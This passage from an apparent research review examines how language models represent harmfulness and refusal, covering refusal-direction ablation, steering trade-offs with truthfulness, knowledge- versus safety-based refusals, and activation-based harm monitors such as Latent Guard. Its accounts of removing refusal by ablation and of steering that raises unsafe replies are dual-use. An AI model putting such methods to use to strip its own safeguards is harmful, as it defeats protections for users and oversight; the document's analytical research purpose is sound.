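At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the cluster of answered harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped instead by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also examined the neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the instruction grouped both the answered harmful requests and the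 refused harmless ones by harmfulness in all three models.

Requests can group by harmfulness at a position where refusal is also represented. Suppose that, at some position, harmfulness contributes a vector of length a and refusal contributes one of length b at right angles to it. The refused harmful cluster is at (a, b) and the answered harmless cluster is at (0, 0). A harmful request that the model answers is at (a, 0), which is a distance b from the first cluster and a from the second, so it is closer to the refused harmful cluster whenever a is greater than b. The test therefore shows only which signal is larger at each position.

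Another possible explanation for the result at the end of the prompt is that the model still represents harmfulness there but gets it wrong, and answers harmful requests because it has come to treat them as harmless. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. Clustering cannot rule it out, so they turned to interventions.

### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, using harmful and harmless instructions, and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, they found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the two, which is low but well above the typical value for random directions. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and finds a similar structure in five model families.

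Adding either direction to the activations for harmless instructions made the models refuse them. By the usual test, both are refusal directions. To tell them apart, the researchers needed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would lead to different words. They described what a user wanted, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

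| Request | Answer without steering | Answer after changing harmfulness | Answer after adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No | No |

In the middle column, the researchers added the harmfulness direction for the harmless request and subtracted it for the harmful one.

The effects of the harmfulness direction are hard to explain unless it makes the model judge requests as more harmful. The direction changed the answer about the cake from "No" and also made the model refuse ordinary requests. A vector that only promoted words of refusal would not have changed the answer, and one that only promoted agreement would not have caused the refusals.

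The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the first row that adding it leaves the model's judgement of harmfulness unchanged. But "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word that models use to refuse. If the direction simply promotes such words, the model would answer "No" even if its judgement had changed. The second row suggests that it does promote them, since adding the direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". If that answer reflected the model's judgement, making the model more likely to refuse a harmful request would also have made it judge the request harmless, which seems unlikely. Neutral labels, such as A and B, would remove the ambiguity.

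In an online discussion of the paper, a reader argued that a model that answers "No" to a question has not declined to answer it, so the direction may not cause refusal in the full sense. One of the researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that the direction seems to elicit words of refusal whose meaning depends on the context. The researcher expected that without the two prescribed answers, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

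This may also explain why Gemma 7B described a harmless request as harmful when Arditi and colleagues steered it. The vector they added may have contained some harmfulness as well as refusal. Alternatively, the model may have started to refuse and then generated the kind of reason that usually follows a refusal.

### Harmfulness as a cause of refusal

Adding harmfulness makes models refuse, so refusal and harmfulness are not independent. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, traced the connection in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they picked out the 20 features that seemed to matter most for refusal. They used the term "refusal features" for those that appeared in every category (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama), and "harm features" for the rest, which varied with the type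 of harm.

They then suppressed the harm features and measured how active the refusal features were at the template tokens after the request. As a control, they did the same with 100 times as many randomly chosen features.

| Model | Fall in refusal features after suppressing harm features | Same, random features | Fall in probability that the reply starts with "I" | Same, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
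| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

(The word "I" stands in for refusal here because many refusals begin with "I cannot" or "I am sorry".)

In another experiment, the researchers changed the harm features but held the refusal features at their original values. Llama's refusals hardly changed, so its harm features seem to act mainly through the refusal features. The same intervention had more effect in Gemma, and the researchers suggest that some of its harm features may influence refusal directly.

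The names of the two groups are less certain than the connection between them. A feature that represented harmfulness in general would be active in all seven categories, so this method would classify it as a refusal feature. Some of what looks like harm causing refusal could therefore be specific kinds of harm activating a general signal for harm. Descriptions of some of the shared features, such as "compliance" and "approval", support the researchers' reading. However, the researchers selected every feature partly for its similarity to the refusal direction, so they would have missed harm features that point elsewhere. They also suppressed features by giving them negative values, which sparse autoencoder features do not normally take.

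*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studies Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for Indian languages. The model's harmfulness direction is nearly the same in English and in Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 at layer 11, but its refusals are less consistent across languages. It can therefore represent a request as harmful in an Indian language without refusing as reliably as it does in English. Harmfulness and refusal are still causally linked, since steering along the harmfulness direction at an earlier stage controlled refusal.

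The influence seems to run mostly from harmfulness to refusal, but some of this asymmetry comes from the design of the network. Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction and the refusal signal at the template tokens that follow. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so changing activations at the template tokens cannot affect the earlier harmfulness signal, whatever the two directions represent. Such a change could only affect how the model represents harmfulness from that point on, which the question about harm was meant to test.

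A selective intervention test like the one in RAVEL would therefore give different results for the two concepts. Changing harmfulness changes both the model's judgement and its refusals, while changing refusal changes the refusals but may leave the judgement largely intact, although the wording of the test makes this uncertain. Complete independence would be a fault in a chat model, whose refusals should depend on whether requests are harmful.

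### Detecting a topic and deciding how to respond

The same distinction applies to topics that models treat as politically sensitive. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) studied nine open models, mostly Chinese, on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Frank distinguishes detecting that a topic is sensitive from "routing", the learned link between detection and a type of response, such as a refusal, a slanted answer or a factual one.

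Frank's linear probes separated 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 matched controls with 100% accuracy in all nine models. This is weak evidence that the models represent political sensitivity, because in Qwen3-8B, probes for food and technology also reached 100%, as did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With 48 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any division of the data. Frank then trained probes on five sensitive subjects and tested them on the sixth, which is harder. In eight models, these probes scored between 94% and 100% at the best layers, which is much better evidence that the models represent political sensitivity in general.

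Removing the political direction affected factual accuracy differently across models. In a combined test of GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, human raters judged 24 of 32 replies to be fully or partly accurate after the removal, compared with 20 of 32 before, and no reply described the wrong event. In Qwen3-8B, 39% of replies described the wrong event, for example by substituting Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen, and another 20% gave a wrong date. Frank concludes that the political direction is entangled with factual knowledge in Qwen but separate from it in the other models.

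There are two reasons to be cautious about this contrast. The three models with intact facts had refused only 4–10% of political prompts before the intervention, so there was little refusal to remove. And in Qwen, Frank subtracted between 2 and 20 times the activation's component along the direction, whereas ordinary directional ablation subtracts it once. At a strength of 8, the projection becomes −7 times its original value, which could disrupt a model's knowledge even if the direction did not represent that knowledge. But Qwen named no wrong events when Frank removed its direction for safety refusals, so strength is probably not the whole explanation.

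Frank also compared the political direction with the direction for safety refusals. They were nearly orthogonal at almost every depth in four of the five models compared. In GLM-4-9B, their cosine similarity was 0.93 in the early layers, but it fell to 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of political prompts. Estimates from small samples were even less stable. For Yi-1.5-9B, the similarity fell from 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts to 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends using at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

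The study uses Yi as its example of a model that detects political sensitivity without responding to it, because Yi never refused the political prompts in English and refused only 6% in Chinese. But the harder probe test did not include Yi, so there is little evidence that it detects political sensitivity in general. GLM-Z1-9B is a better example of how the response can vary. It answered all 32 sensitive questions in English, many in accurate detail, but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese.

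A model can also react strongly to a topic without refusing, and counting refusals can miss this. Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of the sensitive questions in Chinese, while two later Qwen3.5 models refused none, but an automated judge gave the later models' answers the maximum score for political slant. Such judges can exaggerate. In a related task, a human rater agreed with the judge on only 14 of the 43 replies it had classified as evasive. Even so, the "answered" column in a four-way comparison may contain several different behaviours.

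### What a monitor could use

A monitor needs less separability than an intervention does. It only has to read the model's judgement of harmfulness correctly when the model fails to refuse, even if changing that judgement would also change refusal.

Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whichever cluster is closer to its activation at the end of the instruction. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. On one group of harmful prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, they report that Latent Guard classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard 3 17.8%. The gap was smaller or absent for some other groups. The harmfulness signal changed little when further training had reversed a model's refusals. The monitor could also identify harmless requests that a model had refused by mistake.

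A monitor's inputs should depend on whether it is meant to detect harm or predict refusal. Yeo and colleagues tested two probes on harmful requests that their models had answered. In Gemma, a probe trained on the full activations to separate harmful from harmless requests classified 48% of them as harmful, while a probe that used only the refusal features classified 15% as harmful. The refusal features better predicted whether the model would refuse, so they were worse at detecting harm in requests the model answered, where a monitor is most needed. In Llama the figures were 97% and 34%, but a probe on random features classified 99% as harmful, so the 97% may not reflect real recognition of harm.

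Even a good monitor would produce many false alarms if harmful requests were rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a monitor catches 75% of those but also flags 1% of harmless requests. It would flag 75 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. Its coverage could also be uneven. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, so a monitor built from examples of fraud and violence might miss other kinds of harm.

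## Is refusal separable from truthfulness?

When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, fell in all 13 models. The losses ranged from 1.0 percentage points in Llama 2 70B to 5.9 in Yi 6B and averaged 3.2. A chat model's refusals should depend on whether requests are harmful, but it is less obvious why its tendency to refuse should affect whether its answers are true.

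A loss of this size could be noise in one model, but is unlikely to be noise in all 13. If each score were as likely to rise as to fall, all 13 would fall about once in 8,000 attempts, though models from the same family are not fully independent. On MMLU, the average loss was only 0.5 points, and three models improved slightly. In every family, the TruthfulQA loss was smaller in larger models. For example, it was 4.6 points in Qwen 1.8B and 1.4 in Qwen 72B.

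### Two explanations for the loss

One explanation is that refusal and truthfulness share part of their representation, so removing the refusal direction also removes something the model uses to prefer true answers. The other is that TruthfulQA contains questions that resemble requests a model would refuse. Arditi and colleagues lean towards the second because the benchmark has categories for misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, where one would expect a model to behave differently without its safety training.

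They illustrate this with the question of why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unaltered Llama 3 8B replied that there was no conclusive evidence for this. After ablation, the model still mentioned the lack of proof, but also suggested why governments might hide "the truth". Neither reply is a refusal, but ablation made the model less likely to object to a false premise, which suggests that the direction may carry a broader tendency to object to what the user has written. Ablation did not remove that tendency altogether. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the ablated Llama 3 70B answered that there was none.

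If TruthfulQA's sensitive content explains the loss, the loss should be concentrated in categories such as conspiracies. A shared representation should also cause losses on bland questions, such as how long to wait before reporting a missing person. Arditi and colleagues report overall scores and the UFO example, which cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers scored TruthfulQA with the settings of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. A model's score is the share of probability it assigns to the true answers in a fixed list of true and false ones. Models don't write answers under these settings, so the ablated ones can't have scored lower by writing fewer refusals. Ablation must have shifted probability from the true answers to the false ones. The settings also leave out the chat template, which contains the tokens where the researchers had found the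 refusal direction, so the effect in an ordinary conversation could be larger or smaller.

### A direction with a smaller side effect

Wollschläger and colleagues found their refusal directions by optimisation, which let them penalise side effects during the search. The penalty was the KL divergence between the ablated and unaltered models' replies to harmless instructions, measured over about 30 tokens. The table compares these directions with the ordinary difference in means.

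| Model | TruthfulQA score without ablation | Loss with the difference in means | Loss with the optimised direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The optimised directions reduced the loss in TruthfulQA score by 40% on average, while preventing refusals about as well as the ordinary ones. This is hard to explain by the benchmark's content alone, because if the loss came only from questions that resemble those a model would refuse, two directions that remove refusal equally well should lower the score by about the same amount. At least part of the loss is therefore avoidable.

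The remaining 60% may be avoidable, because the penalty covered replies to everyday instructions and did not specifically protect true answers about misconceptions. A search that also penalised changes on such questions might find a direction with a smaller loss. If it failed, that would be better evidence that the two concepts are entangled. The problem also may not shrink as models grow. In the table, Qwen 2.5 14B lost twice as much as the 1.5-billion-parameter version with the difference in means.

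### Knowing, being truthful and abstaining

Some of the confusion comes from treating knowledge, truthfulness and abstention as the same thing. Suppose a user asks a model for a basketball player's year of birth. Knowledge is being able to recall the year, truthfulness is not stating a wrong one, and abstention is declining to answer, whether because the model can't recall the year or because it treats the question as an invasion of privacy.

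A model can be truthful by abstaining, whether or not it knows the answer. A change in how often it abstains can therefore change how truthful it is without changing what it knows. For example, a model might know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, decline to answer 30 and invent false answers to the other 10. If an intervention stopped it from abstaining, it would give 40 false answers, even though it still knew the same 60 answers.

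Fixed-answer tests such as the leaderboard's version of TruthfulQA avoid this problem because the model cannot abstain, but they therefore show little about what it would do if it could. Written-answer tests let the model abstain, so they have the problem unless they also score whether answers are informative, as Li and colleagues did.

### Raising truthfulness and measuring refusal

The TruthfulQA results come from changing refusal and measuring truthfulness. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) did the reverse. On Llama 3 8B, they tested two existing methods for making models more truthful: Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention on attention heads, and TruthX, which uses a separate network to learn a truthful direction. Both methods raised the model's TruthfulQA score but also made it give unsafe replies to more of the harmful requests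 in two test sets, AdvBench and StrongReject.

Larger models showed a similar problem. With Li and colleagues' method, the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat gave unsafe replies to 26%, 9% and 21% of AdvBench requests. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report the rates without steering, but in Zheng and colleagues' tests of safety prompts, Llama 2 Chat answered none of the harmful questions.

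The researchers then looked for a single direction for hallucination, which they define as giving false information despite having access to the correct facts. They obtained it by training one added vector on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. Steering Llama 3 8B by a negative multiple of this vector should make it more truthful.

| Steering strength | Accuracy on TruthfulQA (%) | Unsafe replies, AdvBench (%) | Unsafe replies, StrongReject (%) |
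|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| −3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| −4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| −5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Unsafe replies increase far out of proportion to the gain in accuracy. At a strength of −2, accuracy rises by 1.2 points and unsafe replies remain rare. One more step adds 4.6 points of accuracy, but the model then gives unsafe replies to more than a quarter of AdvBench requests.

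Steering strongly in any direction might weaken refusals, and the table has no comparison with a random vector of the same length. Accuracy rose, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain all the results, but it is unclear what the accuracy figures measure. Elsewhere in the study, the same unsteered model scores 34.8% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with one correct answer per question, so the 14.4% in this table must measure something else.

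### Why the two effects have opposite signs

The results so far seem to conflict. Removing refusal made models less truthful, which suggests that the two concepts support each other, but making a model more truthful reduced its refusals, as if the two compete. A single shared component could not easily produce both effects.

However, the two experiments measure different quantities, and both results can hold in one model. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the truthfulness direction is (0, 1), while later layers read refusal along (1, −0.5) and truthfulness along (0.5, 1). An activation of (1, 1) then gives a refusal reading of 0.5 and a truthfulness reading of 1.5. Ablating the refusal direction leaves (0, 1), which lowers the truthfulness reading to 1. Adding one unit of the truthfulness direction to the original activation gives (1, 2), which lowers the refusal reading to 0. So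 although the two directions are orthogonal, the refusal component raises the truthfulness reading and the truthfulness component lowers the refusal reading.

The two studies may also mean different things by truthfulness. Mahmoud and colleagues' definition includes not withholding harmless information unnecessarily, so an overcautious refusal counts against truthfulness. This almost guarantees some trade-off between refusal and truthfulness. Arditi and colleagues' test gives no credit for answering more freely, and a model that stops objecting to false premises can only score lower as a result.

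### The same attention heads

To explain the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for attention heads that contribute to both behaviours. They disabled one head at a time and measured how much the log probabilities of a right and a wrong answer fell. Each head's score was

C = (fall for the wrong answer) − (fall for the right answer)

so a positive score means that the head supports wrong answers. If disabling a head lowers the log probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1, for instance, its score is 0.4. The researchers repeated the procedure with refusals and harmful replies in place of right and wrong answers, and found what they describe as a notable overlap between the two sets of heads. Suppressing 20 of the overlapping heads made the model refuse much less often.

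This test's design makes some overlap likely whatever the heads do. In both versions, the model chose between options labelled A and B, so a head that helps it handle multiple-choice questions could score highly in both. The researchers also chose the 157 requests for the refusal analysis because steering towards truthfulness had made the model answer them. This selection favours heads that the steering affects.

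Real overlap between heads would not rule out separability either. Each head in Llama 3 8B computes a 128-dimensional vector, which has room for two signals along different directions. Mahmoud and colleagues relied on this possibility when they tried to separate the behaviours with a sparse autoencoder. They identified features important for refusal and features important for wrong answers, and discarded any that were important for both. They then trained the models on common-sense questions, removing from each update the part that would alter the refusal features.

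| Model and training | Unsafe replies, AdvBench (%) | Unsafe replies, StrongReject (%) | TruthfulQA, one correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 0.8 | 0.3 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary training | 2.9 | 1.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal features protected | 0.6 | 0.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before | 0.2 | 1.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary training | 0.6 | 3.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, refusal features protected | 0.0 | 1.6 | 49.3 |

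(The "ordinary training" rows use LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights.)

With the refusal features protected, both models became slightly more accurate on TruthfulQA and refused about as reliably as before. Some of the differences are small. On AdvBench, 2.9% is about 15 requests and 0.6% is about 3. But protecting 100 random features in each layer left Llama at 3.1%, so the choice of features seems to matter. The choice mattered much more when a tenth of the training examples were harmful (4% with the refusal features protected, 40% with random ones).

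These results show that a model can gain a little accuracy, about 2 points on TruthfulQA, without losing its refusals. But the gains are too small to show that the steep trade-off from steering is avoidable, and the researchers did not repeat the steering experiment with the refusal features protected.

### Refusing for safety and refusing for lack of knowledge

A model that declines a question because it does not know the answer is abstaining in order to be truthful. If it uses the same mechanism to decline harmful requests, changing one kind of refusal could change the other. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues compare the two kinds using 213 sets of four requests. The requests in each set have nearly the same wording, as in this example:

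| | The model should decline | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Phone number of a character in a novel | Phone number of the Library of Congress |
| Safety | Phone number of a named neighbour | Phone number of the building's management office |

GPT-4o-mini wrote 600 candidate pairs. The researchers filtered them, added the answerable versions, and kept only sets where all six models declined or answered each prompt as intended. Three of the models were the standard chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The other three were copies that the researchers trained further, first to decline questions they could not answer and then to decline unsafe requests, so that both kinds of refusal had a similar training history.

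While choosing this order, the researchers also tested models with only one kind of extra training. These tests show how each kind affected the other behaviour.

| Model | Trivia questions declined, before and after safety training (%) | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests refused, before and after knowledge training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2 → 32.3 | 26.4 → 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5 → 40.0 | 35.3 → 54.8 |
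| Gemma 2 9B | 12.2 → 41.9 | 82.8 → 68.6 |

Safety training made all three models decline many more trivia questions, including some they had previously answered correctly. In Llama, correct answers fell from 63% to 49%. Training on knowledge made two of the models more likely to refuse harmless requests, but made Gemma less likely to. These results show that the two kinds of refusal were not independent in practice. However, further training changes a model in many ways, so the results do not identify a particular shared direction.

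### How much the two directions overlap

Son and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each of the two kinds of refusal, using activations at the last token of the prompt and subtracting those for each request's own answerable version. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked in the first half of the network, at 0.79 for Llama and Qwen and 0.71 for Gemma. In the copies with extra training, it was 0.75 for Llama and Qwen and 0.70 for Gemma. It was 0.78 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.72 for Gemma 3 12B, two newer models.

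These values are well above the near-zero similarity expected of two random directions, but 0.5 may be a better baseline. Both sets of answerable requests ask for ordinary public information, so their average activations may be nearly the same. That alone could produce a similarity of about 0.5, as in Joad and colleagues' comparison of 11 kinds of refusal, so only similarity above 0.5 is good evidence of a shared mechanism.

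The researchers also split each direction into a common part, which lies halfway between the two, and a specific part at right angles to it. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1, and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39. The first figure sounds more impressive than a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, but it contains the same information, since

length of the common part = √((1 + cosine similarity) / 2)

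Two completely orthogonal directions would have a common part of 0.71 by this measure.

The results from probes were less symmetrical. The researchers trained one probe to distinguish unsafe requests from their answerable versions and another to do the same for unknowable requests, then tested each probe on the other's data.

| Model | Knowledge probe on knowledge | Safety probe on safety | Safety probe on knowledge | Knowledge probe on safety |
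|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

The safety probes were about as accurate on knowledge as on safety, but the knowledge probes were not much better than guessing on safety. The same pattern appeared in the models with extra training, in the two newer models, and, for one of the newer models, on a second dataset of 125 matched examples. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals depend more on the shared part, and that knowledge refusals depend more on a separate judgement about whether the question is answerable.

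How the dataset was built suggests a simpler explanation. The instructions for writing answerable knowledge questions called for widely known entities, such as the Library of Congress, but the safe versions of the unsafe requests often concern the user's own records or building. A knowledge probe could therefore succeed by detecting whether a request names something famous. This would not help on the safety examples, where neither version has to name anything famous. Accuracy also depends on the probe's cutoff, so a knowledge probe might rank the safety examples better than its accuracy of 0.59 suggests.

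### When the two kinds of refusal diverge

Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. To find where the reasons diverge, they took the final layer's knowledge direction, removed the part it shares with the safety direction, and measured safety refusals and knowledge refusals along the remainder at every layer. Both measurements stayed near zero through most of the network and separated sharply in the last few layers.

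Some of this separation follows from the method. The specific parts of two directions are always exactly opposite, so the measurements had to differ in sign at the final layer. Activations also tend to grow through the network, which magnifies late differences. The pattern persisted when the researchers took the specific part from other layers, so the method may not explain all of it. But the uneven probe transfer was present from the early layers, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the model determines the reason only at the end.

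To interpret the directions, the researchers passed them through the model's output layer and looked at which words became more likely. In Llama, the common direction promoted "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". These results fit the proposal, although they are more direct evidence about the wording of a refusal than about the decision to refuse.

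In the behavioural test, adding either direction made the models refuse answerable requests of both kinds. The effect was strong in Llama, moderate in Qwen and weak in Gemma. Adding only the part specific to each direction changed the reason the models gave, which was missing information for one and safety for the other, but this is based on a single matched pair of requests.

Son and colleagues added directions but did not ablate them, so their results do not show whether removing the safety direction would make a model invent answers to questions it cannot answer. Joad and colleagues found that removing a safety-derived direction in Gemma had less effect on refusals of impossible or unclear requests, which suggests that a model would invent answers only some of the time.

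### Recognising what the model knows

A model can decline a question for lack of knowledge only if it has some signal that the knowledge is missing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for that signal in Gemma 2 with questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active on one group and not the other.

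The best features worked across all four subjects and lay in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another, an unknown-entity feature, was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented title *20 Angry Men*. The unknown-entity features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, as expected if they track recognition.

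The researchers tested the features' effect on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, while ablating it greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects. The interventions were strong, with added vectors about twice as long as the activations, but the researchers also tested ten random features at the same strength for comparison.

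The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. As with the refusal direction, chat training seems to have built on a distinction already present in the base model.

The unknown-entity feature triggers refusals, but it also affects some attention heads that retrieve facts about an entity by attending to its name. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the feature made these heads attend to the name less, even for famous entities, while adding the known-entity feature made them attend to it more. So an intervention meant to make a model abstain also interferes with its ability to recall the answer, and a test that counted only refusals would not detect this.

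A model can also recognise an entity without knowing the answer to a particular question about it. The researchers set aside the refusals and looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The model can therefore answer a question even when its internal features indicate that the answer is likely to be wrong.

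### Pairs that remain untested

Researchers have ablated safety refusal and measured truthfulness, steered truthfulness and measured safety refusal, and altered entity recognition and measured both abstention and recall, but mostly in different models and with different vectors. Ferrando and colleagues counted only refusals that cited a lack of information, so it is unclear whether their features affect the refusal of harmful requests. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) widens the comparison by changing one detail of a prompt at a time to compute separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety.

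Not every model has a truthfulness direction suitable for testing separability. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares refusal directions with directions that predict whether the model's own answer will be correct. Intervening along the refusal direction made every reply in Qwen3 and Gemma begin with a typical refusal word. In Qwen3-1.7B, the correctness direction predicted errors little better than question difficulty did, and pushing in opposite directions along it did not have opposite effects. A direction like this cannot be used to test separability. Llama's activations contained more information about correctness.

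The most direct test would use one model in which both directions work. Researchers could ablate the refusal direction and ask the model to label simple statements as true or false, as Marks and Tegmark did. They could then steer along the truthfulness direction at several strengths and count refusals. Simple statements would also help explain the TruthfulQA loss, because statements such as comparisons of two numbers don't involve conspiracies or stereotypes.

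## What else changes when a single concept is steered?

Even a clean test of refusal and truthfulness would cover only one pair of concepts. Steering could change many other behaviours, but most studies measure only a few. Two projects have measured many. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steers three safety-related behaviours and looks for changes in a broad set of others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measures how steering each of about 50 behaviours affects 67 behaviours.

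### A benchmark for side effects

The expanded version of the first project, *SteeringSafety*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It covers nine safety perspectives with 18 datasets and tests five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three of the methods use a difference in means and two use principal component analysis.

The researchers steered each model to refuse less, to hallucinate less or to show less bias. They then scored it on all the datasets and summarised the side effects as

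Entanglement = √[average of (score after steering − score before)²]

where the average covers only datasets outside the steered perspective. Suppose there are four such datasets, and steering leaves two unchanged, raises one by 6 points and lowers one by 8. The entanglement is √[(0 + 0 + 36 + 64)/4] = 5 points, although the average score fell by only half a point.

Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling, but it also removes their signs, so Siu and colleagues split the total into a harmful part and a beneficial part. In the example these are √(64/4) = 4 and √(36/4) = 3. Since 5² = 4² + 3², the harmful share of the squared total is 16/25, or 64%.

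The table gives their results for refusal and hallucination, averaged over models and methods.

| Perspective measured | Entanglement from steering refusal (points) | Harmful share | Entanglement from steering hallucination (points) | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 99% | 4.2 | 62% |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 92% | 6.9 | 90% |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 30% | 3.1 | 61% |
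| Hallucination | 3.2 | 72% | – | – |
| Refusal | – | – | 0.8 | 70% |
| Bias | 2.8 | 88% | 2.9 | 83% |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 93% | 1.1 | 91% |

Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared total across all three kinds of steering, but only 52% of the individual changes, so the harmful ones tended to be larger. The effect of refusal steering on social behaviours alone contributes more than a third of the squared total, and without it the harmful share would be about 76%.

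The social behaviours are flattering the user, favouring the developer's brand, posing as a person, and encouraging the user to form an attachment. Joad and colleagues found that a direction derived from safety prompts also supports some refusals of requests that treat the model as human, which may help explain why these behaviours are linked to refusal. A model that stops declining such requests may start to describe a childhood or a favourite food, which would count as posing as a person.

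In the standard setting, three of the five methods hardly changed refusals, so these averages probably understate the side effects of successfully removing refusal. For Gemma-2-2B, Arditi and colleagues' method produced no direction that passed the check on harmless prompts. The benchmark took directions only from the last token of the prompt, so a search over more token positions might have found one.

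### TruthfulQA and hallucination

Like Arditi and colleagues, Siu and colleagues found that steering refusal affects TruthfulQA scores. Siu and colleagues' version of the test asks a chat model to choose between a true answer and a popular misconception, and it includes the chat template that the earlier test left out. The effect therefore does not depend on the leaderboard's unusual format.

Epistemic integrity covers two datasets: TruthfulQA and one that tests for "sneaking", which is changing a text's meaning when asked to rephrase or summarise it. The harmful part of refusal steering's effect on the two together was 3.6 points. Even if all of it came from TruthfulQA, the typical loss there would be only about 5 points (3.6 × √2).

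Removing refusal reduced sneaking in Llama and Qwen, which helps explain why most of the change in epistemic integrity was beneficial. Perhaps the unaltered models soften objectionable opinions when they rephrase them. The same intervention improved one kind of truthfulness and worsened another.

Siu and colleagues found that steering against hallucination changed refusal by only 0.8 points. Mahmoud and colleagues had found that steering Llama 3 8B towards truthfulness could sharply reduce its refusals, but only at higher strengths. Siu and colleagues limited the strength to three times a unit vector and discarded directions that disturbed harmless prompts, so their smaller effect may be due to weaker steering.

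The side effects also depended on the method. Two methods aimed to reduce invented facts in Llama. One also made the model contradict a supplied document less often, while the other made it do so more often. Another method, aimed at hallucination in Gemma, had an effectiveness-to-entanglement ratio of −0.96. Entanglement cannot be negative, so the method must have made hallucination worse.

### Steering only some prompts

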